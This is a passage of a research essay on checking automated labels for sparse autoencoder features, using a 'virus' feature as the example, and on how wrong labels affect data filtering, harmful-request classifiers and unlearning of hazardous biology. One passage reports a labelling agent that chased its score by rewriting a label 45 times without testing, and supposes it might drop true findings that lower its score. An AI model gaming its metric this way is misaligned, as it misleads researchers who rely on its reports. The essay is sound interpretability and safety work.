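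Fuzzing would be especially likely to give the label "infection" a high score even if the feature responded only to the word "virus". The correct marks would be on "virus" and the wrong ones on words like "table", so the scorer could easily tell them apart. Detection would be nearly as likely to miss the error if the inactive passages came from random text, which seldom mentions infection. The labels "the word 'virus'" and "self-spreading infection" could therefore score almost the same. To separate them, the scorer needs passages about infection that don't contain "virus".

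High scores are also possible without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The passages are 17 tokens long, and the middle token has the strongest activation in 91.3% of those that activate the feature. A rule that accepts a passage whenever its middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

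The language models may not have used the shortcut. Each scorer saw 16 passages in which the middle token would have given the wrong answer, and the scorers seldom followed it. Chen also had to reconstruct the marks, because Neuronpedia doesn't store them, and the rule's score fell to 0.880 when he assumed that the wrong marks were placed at random. Still, the result means that a score needs a baseline, which an investigator can get by giving the scorer another feature's label. On passages without a fixed centre, one scorer had an average simulation score of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, which is good evidence that it was using the labels.

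### Four errors in a label for a virus feature

Suppose the feature encodes self-spreading infection. The table gives four wrong or incomplete labels, each with a text on which it makes a false prediction.

| Error | Label | Text | Label predicts | Feature is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | "biological viruses" | a worm spreads through an office network | inactive | active |
| Too broad | "harmful agents" | a factory poisons a well | active | inactive |
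| Right domains, wrong concept | "diagnosing and repairing bodies and machines" | a surgeon sets a broken leg | active | inactive |
| List of senses | "computer viruses and biological viruses" | a chain of bank failures | inactive | active |

EleutherAI illustrates the first two errors with a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers text that does not activate the feature. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "stop" after "won't".

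A label with the wrong concept is harder to notice because it sounds relevant to every example. Passages about infection often mention doctors or technicians, so a labelling model could easily name repair as the common theme. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a case in which Delphi's label attributed a feature's activity to the preposition "on" when the feature responded to nouns related to television. The two presumably occur together in phrases like "on TV".

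A list of senses can be accurate for every passage collected and still miss what connects them. One of Paulo and colleagues' features may be an example. The label written from its strongest activations described the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. The label written from the whole range of activations listed buffers, zones and cushions along with "buff" and "Buffy", and raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The obvious common factor is the spelling "buff", which neither label mentions. A feature whose label lists several kinds of virus could likewise be a word-form feature.

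If the feature combines two unrelated concepts, however, the list is the correct label. The tests in a third domain determine whether the list is an error.

### An example with invented counts

In an invented example, a feature for self-spreading infection is active on 100 texts in a sample, 90 medical and 10 about computing. The investigator scores labels by detection, first with 100 random inactive texts and then with 100 close negatives, which are inactive texts that resemble the activating ones. The close negatives are about poisonings, burglaries, broken bones and firewalls.

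With the label "biological viruses", the scorer accepts the 90 medical texts, misses the 10 computing ones and rejects all the random texts. Its balanced accuracy is (90% + 100%)/2, or 95%. With "harmful agents", it accepts all 100 activating texts and only one of the random texts, perhaps a news story about a snakebite, for a balanced accuracy of 99.5%.

The scorer wrongly accepts 60 of the 100 close negatives under "harmful agents", so that label's balanced accuracy falls to (100% + 40%)/2, or 70%. "Biological viruses" stays at 95% because none of the close negatives is about a virus. The last column of the next table weights recall on medicine and computing equally.

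| Label | Random negatives | Close negatives | Close negatives, equal weight for domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Biological viruses" | 95% | 95% | 75% |
| "Harmful agents" | 99.5% | 70% | 70% |
| "Computer viruses and biological viruses" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Self-spreading infection" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Close negatives expose the label that is too broad, but not the one that omits computing. When a label misses a domain, its score falls by only half of that domain's share of the activating texts. If 1% of the activating texts were about computing, "biological viruses" would still score 99.5%. Weighting the domains equally fixes this, and reporting recall separately for each domain (100% for medicine and 0% for computing) makes the omission even clearer.

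Simulation has the same weakness. If each activating text has one active token and active tokens are rare, a simulator that predicts every medical activation and no computing ones has a correlation of about 0.95 with the real activations. If the activations are 8 in medicine and 3 in computing, the correlation rises to 0.99, because missed weak activations affect it less.

Random negatives also hide how often a broad label is wrong in ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their data. A feature active on 0.1% of 100,000 texts would be active on 100. If a scorer using the label "harmful agents" accepted all 100 and 1% of the rest, it would select about 1,100 texts, and the feature would be active on only about 9% of them. The scorer's balanced accuracy would still be 99.5%.

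The last two labels score perfectly in every column, although they are different descriptions of what the feature encodes. Their predictions would differ only on text from another domain, such as the chain of bank failures.

### Close negatives and structured labels

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. They developed a way to find close negatives, which are sentences similar to the activating ones that don't activate the feature, and report that these expose biases in existing labelling methods. They also improved the labels by giving them several components and by refining them step by step through a branching search.

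For a virus feature, one component of the explanation might cover pathogens and another malware. This would keep the computing examples that a single short phrase might omit. It could still lead to the fourth error, because the feature might also respond to infection in other contexts even if both components are accurate.

An investigator who looks for close negatives by searching for sentences similar to a report on influenza will find other reports on influenza. The feature may be inactive on some of them because of absorption, and the correct label would then lose points for accepting text about infection, so the investigator should test for absorption before concluding that the label is too broad. Similar sentences also tend to come from the same subjects as the originals, so a search in medicine and computing is unlikely to find the bank failures.

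EleutherAI suggests creating counterexamples by replacing activating words with synonyms that do not activate the feature. Replacing "virus" with "pathogen" would be one such test. EleutherAI also had a model write new texts from each label, as PRISM does, and found that for a significant fraction of labels, the texts did not activate the feature. But if a label were ambiguous, such as "viruses", the model might write ten texts about influenza, and the label would pass even if the feature responded only to disease.

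### Labels from an agent that runs experiments

Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme, compared Delphi's labels with those of an agent that could run its own tests. They started with Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of a dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and judged 19 of them (38%) faulty. Seven did not match the range of text that activated the feature, and another seven described the input when the feature was better explained by its effect on the output. Two were factually wrong, including the label "short substrings" for a feature that responded to tokens ending in "u". The remaining three were unclear or too long.

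With a sample of only 50, the true rate of faulty labels for that dictionary could be from about 26% to 52%. The count also depends on Parkhamchuk and Payne's criteria, which included readability. If the three labels that were merely hard to use didn't count as faulty, the rate would be 32%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent was a language model with tools for sampling passages across activation strengths, reading the words a feature promotes, and steering the model under study. It could also write texts to test a hypothesis, including pairs differing in one element and texts meant to prove the hypothesis wrong. An investigator would want similar tests for a virus feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the agent's labels for 27 features with Delphi's and with those of human interpretability researchers.

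| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The embedding score measures whether a label is closer in meaning to activating texts than to inactive ones. The human labels scored almost as well as the others on this measure but much worse on detection and fuzzing. The gap probably comes more from the scoring than from the labels. For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human labels better by their own criteria and think the qualifications in them led the scorer to make mistakes.

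They suggest that some features have no pattern that fits in one sentence, which would limit how high any label can score, but they call their evidence for this weak. Another possible reason is that Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the automatic labels and did the scoring, so it may have found its own style easier to apply. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reduces this problem by having two models from different companies score each other's labels.

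The agent tended to focus on raising its score. On one feature, it tested four theories over five rounds, then rewrote the label 45 times without running more tests, for a gain of about 2%. It seldom used steering, which did not improve detection or fuzzing scores. An agent working on a virus feature might discover that the feature also responds to bank failures, then drop them from the label because "viruses" scores higher on ordinary text. To avoid this, the investigator could give the scorer a short version of the label and publish a fuller one for readers.

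The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, while Paulo and colleagues estimate that their pipeline can produce a million labels for $200. The agent is thousands of times more expensive per feature, but affordable for the few features an investigator plans to rely on.

### One label for many features

A label can describe a feature accurately without distinguishing it from other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) studied 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human researchers had labelled for an earlier project. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features in 18 layers.

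McCann calls this descriptive collision, and measures how much uncertainty remains once a reader knows the label:

$$H(F \mid A) = \sum_{\text{labels}} \frac{n}{N}\log_2 n$$

Here *N* is the number of features and *n* is the number that share a given label. The result for the 722 features was 2.85 bits, which is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

The 82.1% figure may not be typical. Many of the most common labels, such as "plural subjects" and "promotes singular verbs", are about grammatical number, so the collection seems to contain many closely related features. Some of the label sharing is also harmless, because a reader who knows a feature's layer can rule out features in other layers. McCann did not measure automatic labels but expects features to share them more often. Automatic labels could match exactly less often, because Delphi's are usually longer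 than this collection's three-word average, but longer labels can mean the same thing in different words.

Similarly, two GPT-2 small features on Neuronpedia, one in layer 1 and one in layer 7, both have labels about malware and ransomware. A claim that GPT-2 small "uses its malware feature" would be ambiguous between them.

Detection doesn't penalise collisions, because it tests each feature separately. McCann proposes a discrimination score, which compares the feature with *k* others that are active on similar text:

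$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

For each other feature *g*, *t*⁺ is a text that activates the original feature but not *g*, and *t*⁻ is a text that activates *g* but not the original. A judge reads the original feature's label and estimates *J*, the probability that the feature is active on a given text. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5.

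This method could help with the two possible virus features in layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B. If one responds to biological viruses and the other to computer viruses, the label "viruses" would score about 0.5 for the first, because it fits an influenza text and a malware text equally well. "Biological viruses" would score close to 1. McCann has not yet tried the method on real features. He estimates that using eight comparison features, with four pairs of texts for each, would take about 32 times as much compute as detection.

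He also proposes an easier correction, which divides the detection score by the number of features with the same label. This seems too crude, because rewording "plural nouns" as "nouns in the plural" would remove the penalty without making the label more informative.

### Can newer methods handle several senses?

Some newer methods generate explanations from the model's activity instead of from examples of text. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, or NLAs. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector **h** into a written explanation. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from the explanation alone. As *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes the objective, training makes the recovered vector point in as similar a direction as possible to the original:

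$$\max_{AV,\,AR}\ \cos\big(AR(AV(\mathbf{h})),\,\mathbf{h}\big)$$

*AV* is the verbalizer and *AR* is the reconstructor. An NLA explains the model's activity on one token in one text, whereas a feature's label has to cover all the texts that activate it. An NLA might correctly describe one occurrence of "virus" as malware and another as influenza, but that would not show what the two occurrences have in common that activates the same feature.

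A good reconstruction is also limited evidence that an explanation is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test with 40 conversations in which the original explanation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. Training rewards an explanation for distinguishing one activation from others, and a few false details make little difference to that. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also argues that an explanation can contain enough information to rebuild an activation without being a true account of it.

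For a virus feature, the false detail could be the kind of virus, which is the point in question. Given a text about laptops, an explanation might describe "a virus spreading between hosts" and wrongly add that the hosts are patients. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* judges each claim in an explanation separately, which would catch this kind of error better than a score for the whole explanation.

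Researchers are trying to reduce the false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026) trained the verbalizer with a model of all the activations that would fit an explanation, instead of a single best guess. This limited the growth of invented claims in three model families. Bazzani and Mossing (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) extended NLAs in ways that reduce the number of false claims. They also found that long training could make NLAs worse at some of the paper's auditing tasks.

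In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea directly to SAE features. They insert a feature's decoder direction into a language model and fine-tune the later layers to write an explanation of it. When they inserted several directions at once, the explanation combined the directions' meanings. This suggests that the method responds to the inserted direction, but it also means an explanation mentioning both malware and disease could come from a shared concept or from a mixture of two.

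Researchers do not seem to have tested these methods systematically on words with several senses. The controlled sentences with "virus", "pathogen", "worm", "fracture" and "firewall" would be a reasonable first test. An NLA's explanations should mention infection for the first three words but not the last two, and name the right domain each time. Until there are results from such tests, the explanations are best treated as hypotheses to test, like the phrases PRISM generates for its clusters.

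### A template for a sound label

A label for a feature that spans domains should record what the investigator tested as well as the conclusion. The table shows such a label for the infection feature from the controlled test of words and meanings, with further invented results for banking and poison.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | model, layer, dictionary and feature number |
| Short label | self-spreading infection |
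| Domains tested | medicine, computing, banking |
| Shared property | something enters a host, multiplies there and spreads to others |
| Known exclusions | "fracture" (0.3), "firewall" (0.5), poison (0.4), a bank that fails because of theft (0.2) |
| Strength by domain | medicine 7.2, computing 6.8, chains of bank failures 3.1 |
| Confidence | high that it is not a word-form feature; moderate that one concept covers all three domains; not tested in other languages or dictionaries |

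The first field prevents confusion between features with the same short label. The figures for medicine and computing are averages over "virus" and the other infection word in each domain, and the response in banking is less than half as strong. The exclusions should come from texts the investigator ran, because an untested exclusion is only a guess about where the concept ends.

An explanation should leave the shared property blank if the evidence doesn't support one. For a feature that responds to malware and disease but not to bank failures, an accurate entry is "active on computer and biological viruses; no common property established". Calling the feature polysemantic would go beyond the evidence, because a single, narrower concept of infection could produce the same result.

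## What a mistaken label does when people act on it

A wrong label for a virus feature does harm only when someone relies on it. Researchers have used features to choose text to remove from training data, to detect dangerous requests and to suppress hazardous knowledge in trained models. Confusing computer viruses with biological ones could cause errors in all three. The studies of these uses do not report results for a virus feature, so the errors this section describes for such a feature are predictions.

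### Filtering training data

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the text they used to train language models. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous capabilities. Their largest model performed on medical text like an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computing power when they removed single tokens, and about a 30th when they removed whole documents.

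Rathi and Radford used SAE features to identify medical tokens so that they could filter them individually. They had one language model write an explanation of each feature in a dictionary of about 16,000 for Gemma 2 9B. A second model used each explanation to classify the feature as related to medical science or not. Rathi and Radford then dropped every explanation with an embedding score below 0.9, which left 600 medical features.

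A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were active on it at four or more standard deviations above their mean. A token next to a medical one also counted if any of the 600 features was active on it at all. This second step was repeated until no more tokens qualified, to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter".

The second model judged each feature by its explanation alone. If a feature for both kinds of virus had the explanation "viral infections", it would probably count as medical, and text about malware could lose tokens. If the explanation were "malware and viruses", the feature would probably not count as medical. That error would matter less, because a word in a medical article usually activates other medical features too. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that 38% of explanations in another dictionary were faulty. At that rate, about 230 of the 600 would be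 faulty, although the cut-off of 0.9 presumably removed some bad ones.

Rathi and Radford required two features partly because the quality of explanations varied. Requiring two protects against one wrong explanation, but not against several features with the same fault. A dictionary might have one feature for viruses and another for infection, and a sentence about an infected laptop could activate both.

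The threshold of four standard deviations may also be lower than it sounds. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on 0.1% of tokens and zero on the rest. Its mean over all tokens is 0.01 and its standard deviation is about 0.32, so the threshold is about 1.3. The feature would exceed that if it responded to malware at a seventh of its usual strength.

Running the autoencoder on a whole training corpus would have taken too much computation, so Rathi and Radford used the labelled tokens to train a smaller classifier. They write that whether "virus" is relevant to virology or to computer security depends entirely on context, so they wanted a classifier that uses the text on both sides of a word. They combined a model that reads left to right with one that reads right to left. The final version had an F1 score of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a standard model.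 These scores are for medical tokens in general, not ambiguous words in particular.

The smaller classifier uses the whole sentence as context for each word, but this cannot fully make up for bad training labels. Gemma's features produced the labels from only the text up to each word.

Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random to measure the effect of wrong labels. The classifier already disagreed with the feature-based labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping 5% of its decisions would raise this to about 15%. Even small increases in error made filtering much less effective, though further errors mattered less once the labels were poor. A lower threshold, which removes more text, partly made up for the lost effectiveness in larger models but also hurt performance on other subjects.

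Random flips don't imitate a mislabelled virus feature well, because the feature's errors would all fall on one topic. Suppose 1 token in 10,000 is about computer viruses and the classifier wrongly removes them all. The classifier's error rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points, but a model trained on the filtered text learns almost nothing about computer viruses. Rathi and Radford found no noticeable loss in science subjects outside biology and medicine, but their tests might not reveal such a gap, because an average over those subjects would hardly change if the model lost one small topic.

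### Classifying dangerous requests

In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team tested whether features could help detect prompts about biological weapons. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues compared a classifier that used feature activations with one that used the model's raw activations. They trained both on synthetic prompts marked harmful or harmless, and presented the results as preliminary.

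The two classifiers performed similarly. Features did as well or slightly better on synthetic prompts if the classifier used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. In a test on Claude 3 Sonnet, raw activations did slightly better on a dataset labelled "human". Features had a clearer advantage on prompts translated into other languages and encodings, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.90. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.)

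Later work did not confirm the advantage. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison on 113 classification tasks. Adding feature-based classifiers to several standard methods brought no gain on average, even with little training data or very unequal classes. Feature-based classifiers also did no better than a standard method when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test text differed from the training text.

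Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the earlier result may have come from a single dataset that happened to suit features, and that the comparison with raw activations may have been too easy. The Anthropic team had taken the highest value of each number in the activation vector across the prompt, which makes little sense when the individual numbers have no meaning. Across 60 tasks, feature-based classifiers that used the highest activations beat a classifier that read only the last token 19.6% of the time, and beat one that combined tokens in a better way 8.7% of the time.

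They also found a feature that identified the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99 but was inactive on the French translation. This shows that the advantage depends on which features the classifier uses, but it doesn't contradict the 2024 result on translated prompts, which concerned a whole classifier.

A wrong label need not affect such a classifier, because training sets the weight of each feature from the marked examples and doesn't use the feature's label. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a single feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

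A feature's label matters once someone uses it to change the classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their labels were to the task, then kept only the top-ranked ones. On two tasks, keeping one feature raised the AUC on unfamiliar text by 0.024 and 0.052. The same procedure would probably have discarded the Italy feature, because its label has nothing to do with Italy. It could also drop a virus feature labelled "malware" from a classifier for biological threats, even if that feature was one of the most useful.

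### False alarms from a "pathogens" feature

A label matters most when an operator uses one feature as a detector without training anything. In an invented example, a company receives a million requests a day and sends any that activate its "pathogens" feature to a slower biosecurity check. The feature is active on 90% of requests about pathogens but also, unknown to the company, on 60% of malware reports.

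| Kind of request | Number | Share flagged | Flags expected from the label | Actual flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About pathogens | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 900 |
| Malware reports | 5,000 | 60% | 0 or 1 | 3,000 |
| Everything else | 994,000 | 0.01% | 99 | 99 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | about 1,000 | about 4,000 |

From the label, the company expects 90% of the flagged requests to be about pathogens. The actual share is

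$$\Pr(\text{pathogens}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{900}{900+3{,}000+99} \approx 22.5\%$$

If ten of the requests about pathogens are dangerous and the feature flags nine of them, reviewers have to find those nine among 4,000 flagged requests instead of 1,000, and three-quarters of their work is on malware reports.

The feature's balanced accuracy would give little warning. It is 94.8%, compared with 95.0% without the response to malware.

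The damage depends on how many malware reports the company receives. At a hospital with the same number of pathogen requests but only 100 malware reports a day, those reports would cause 60 false alarms, and 85% of all flags would be correct. At a security company with 100,000 malware reports, they would cause 60,000 false alarms, and 1.5% of flags would be correct. An operator therefore has to test the feature on its own traffic, because a test on somebody else's would give the wrong share of correct flags.

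Raising the activation needed for a flag could help if the feature responds more weakly to malware. In the earlier invented counts, the feature was active on 60% of passages about biological viruses and 40% of those about computer viruses. A cut-off of 5 would lower these shares to 42% and 6%, removing most of the false alarms but also almost a third of the correct flags.

### When one wrong label is tolerable

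When a classifier uses many features, as real ones do, a mistake about one of them should matter little unless the others are mislabeled in the same way. Suppose a classifier for pathogens adds 3 points if a "pathogens" feature is active, 2 for an "infection" feature and 2 for an "outbreak" feature, and flags any text that scores above 5. A malware report scores 3 and isn't flagged if only the "pathogens" feature responds to malware, but it scores 7 and is flagged if all three do.

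Shared mistakes are quite likely for viruses because computing borrowed "infection" and "outbreak" from biology along with "virus". Feature splitting makes this worse because a wide dictionary may contain several virus features with the same fault.

Training data can correct even a shared mistake. If the harmless examples include malware reports, training can give a negative weight to a feature for computer security. A weight of −4 would lower the malware report's score from 7 points to 3. But if the harmless examples are all recipes and homework questions, nothing in the data would push the weight below zero.

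The 2024 study describes a classifier that used many features but failed because of one bad feature. That feature responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. In the synthetic data, these instructions mostly appeared in harmless prompts, so the classifier learned to treat them as a sign of harmlessness. Bricken and colleagues added each of three such instructions separately to 300 harmful prompts, and the classifier judged almost all of the 900 altered prompts harmless.

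The description of the formatting feature was accurate. The classifier based on raw activations failed in the same way, so the problem was in the training data, and reading the features helped the researchers find it. A virus feature could cause a similar failure if the harmless examples included many malware reports and few harmful prompts used the word "virus". The classifier might then learn to treat the feature as a sign of harmlessness.

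A mislabeled feature does much more harm in a small classifier. Bricken and colleagues also trained decision trees, which are easier to understand but less accurate. They show a simplified tree with three features, which respond to mentions of dangerous pathogens, making a substance airborne, and keeping a pathogen viable. Each branch depends on little more than whether a feature is active. If the pathogen feature also responded to malware, every malware report that activated it would go down the wrong branch. The tree has only two levels, so at most one other feature could correct the mistake.

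### Suppressing hazardous biology

Developers may want a model to lose its knowledge of biological weapons but keep the rest of its knowledge of biology. Researchers call this selective removal unlearning, and they often measure its success with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They check for side effects with MMLU, a similar test of many ordinary subjects.

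Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove knowledge from two small Gemma models by suppressing features. They chose features that were often active on text related to biological weapons and rarely active on Wikipedia text. Whenever one of these features was active, they set its activation to a fixed negative number.

One of the features responded to text about evolution, natural selection and mutations. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99 when the feature was set to zero. Setting it to around −20 made the model give a wrong answer with equal confidence. The feature also responded to general web text about adaptation, survival and advantages, but its maximum activation there was 2.6, compared with 10.9 on the text about evolution.

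Setting a feature to a fixed negative value changes weak activations almost as much as strong ones. If the value is −20, an activation of 10 changes by 30 and an activation of 1 changes by 21. Suppose a "pathogens" feature has an activation of 10 on text about disease and 1 on text about malware. An investigator might dismiss the malware response as noise, but the intervention would change the feature 70% as much on malware text as on disease text.

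Farrell and colleagues did not choose features by their labels, but their procedure could still select a feature that also responds to malware. Malware is rare on Wikipedia, their comparison text, so such a feature could easily stay below their limit of activating on about 1% of tokens. Later studies used other comparison texts. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, compared hazardous biology with harmless biology, and *CRISP* (2025) uses harmless text from the same domain as the hazardous text. These comparisons protect ordinary biology better than Wikipedia does, but when the domain is biology, the texts still include no malware.

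When Farrell and colleagues suppressed 10 to 50 features at once, the model lost about as much hazardous knowledge as with RMU, a method that retrains the model so that its activity on hazardous text becomes random. But it did worse on unrelated MMLU questions than with RMU. Muhamed and colleagues reduced these side effects by adding a second condition.

In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) first calculate the share of tokens in a text on which at least one chosen feature is active. They suppress the features only if this share is above a threshold, which they usually set so that 95% of ordinary text falls below it. The next table shows their results for biology as percentages of the questions that the original model reliably got right.

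| Method | Hazardous biology | College computer science | Human aging | All ordinary subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues | 59.2 | 100 | 96.5 | 99.0 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 29.6 | 100 | 97.6 | 99.3 |

Guessing would score 25% on hazardous biology, so the last method removed nearly all of the measured knowledge. Both feature-based methods had side effects only in human aging, the ordinary subject closest to biology. The table includes only settings that kept about 99% of the ordinary answers, so harsher settings could do more damage.

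The perfect scores in computer science are weaker evidence than they look. Another method in the same comparison scored 88.9% in that subject, which, together with its overall score, implies there were only nine questions. Nine general computer science questions could easily miss a loss of knowledge about malware. For the cybersecurity run, Muhamed and colleagues replaced computer science with biology, which is a more useful check for a virus feature.

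The second condition would probably protect most malware reports from one mislabelled feature. If a virus feature is active on 12 tokens of a 200-token report, the share is 6%, and any threshold above that would leave the report unchanged. Farrell and colleagues' method would change all 12 tokens. But once a text passes the threshold, the method with the threshold sets every chosen feature to a large negative value on every token. This could happen to a report about ransomware in a hospital laboratory because of its medical vocabulary.

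Muhamed and colleagues also tried choosing features by label alone, searching Neuronpedia for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and taking the top 20 features for each. The cybersecurity list included features for national security, for safety measures in various contexts and for technology in general. This version still did better than both RMU and the method of Farrell and colleagues, so some badly chosen features evidently did not make it fail. The threshold helped, but they picked the best of nine for each subject, which probably made the results look better than they would be in practice. Two of the biology features were active around words like "bacteria" and "infection", and "infection" also appears in malware reports. Muhamed and colleagues warn that misreading a feature could remove valuable knowledge or leave harmful knowledge in place.

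Khoriaty and colleagues relied on a label in another way. When any hazardous-biology feature was active, they set one other feature, which Neuronpedia labelled as about refusal, to a large negative value. Accuracy fell from 58.6% to 27.2% on hazardous biology and from 57.1% to 53.5% on ordinary subjects. This success does not support the label, because pushing a real refusal feature far below zero should, if anything, make refusals less likely. The model's output under attack was gibberish, so the intervention may have worked just by disrupting the model.

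Developers can also avoid features altogether. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects raw activations. It lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. The method doesn't rely on feature labels, but it could still damage what the model knows about biological viruses. MMLU has roughly 14,000 questions, of which fewer than 200 are about virology. The fall amounts to about 120 questions, so the model could have lost most of its virology without a larger fall in the total. Ait Hou and Hwa's attempts to edit one sense of a word without affecting the other show how hard this can be.

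### How much testing each use needs

Individual labels need the least testing when a trained classifier uses many features. Its operator should test the whole classifier on malware reports, medical questions and texts that combine the two, then estimate the number of false alarms from how many of each it receives in actual use. If the classifier uses only a few features, or if someone plans to remove features because of their labels, each of those features needs the controlled test with "virus", "pathogen", "worm", "fracture" and "firewall".

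Data filtering needs more testing because developers discover mistakes only after they have trained a model. With 600 features, they could start with those that respond to words shared by medicine and other fields, such as "virus", "infection" and "immunity". Labelling all 600 with Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent would cost roughly $230 to $1,000, very little compared with the cost of training a large model. Developers should also run the finished classifier on computing text and read what it marks as medical. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could add back wrongly removed text through further training at reasonable cost, but someone would first have to notice that it was missing.

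Unlearning warrants the most testing per feature, because it acts on the feature directly and can turn weak responses into large changes. It usually involves only 10 to 50 features, so an investigator can run the controlled test on each one, including its weak activations. The investigator should also test the model before and after unlearning on a few hundred questions about malware and ordinary virology, scoring the two subjects separately. For a feature that responds to both kinds of virus, the investigator should compare the scores with and without that feature in the suppressed set. If suppressing it removes much of the model's knowledge of malware but little hazardous biology, the developer should leave it out of the set, whatever its label.
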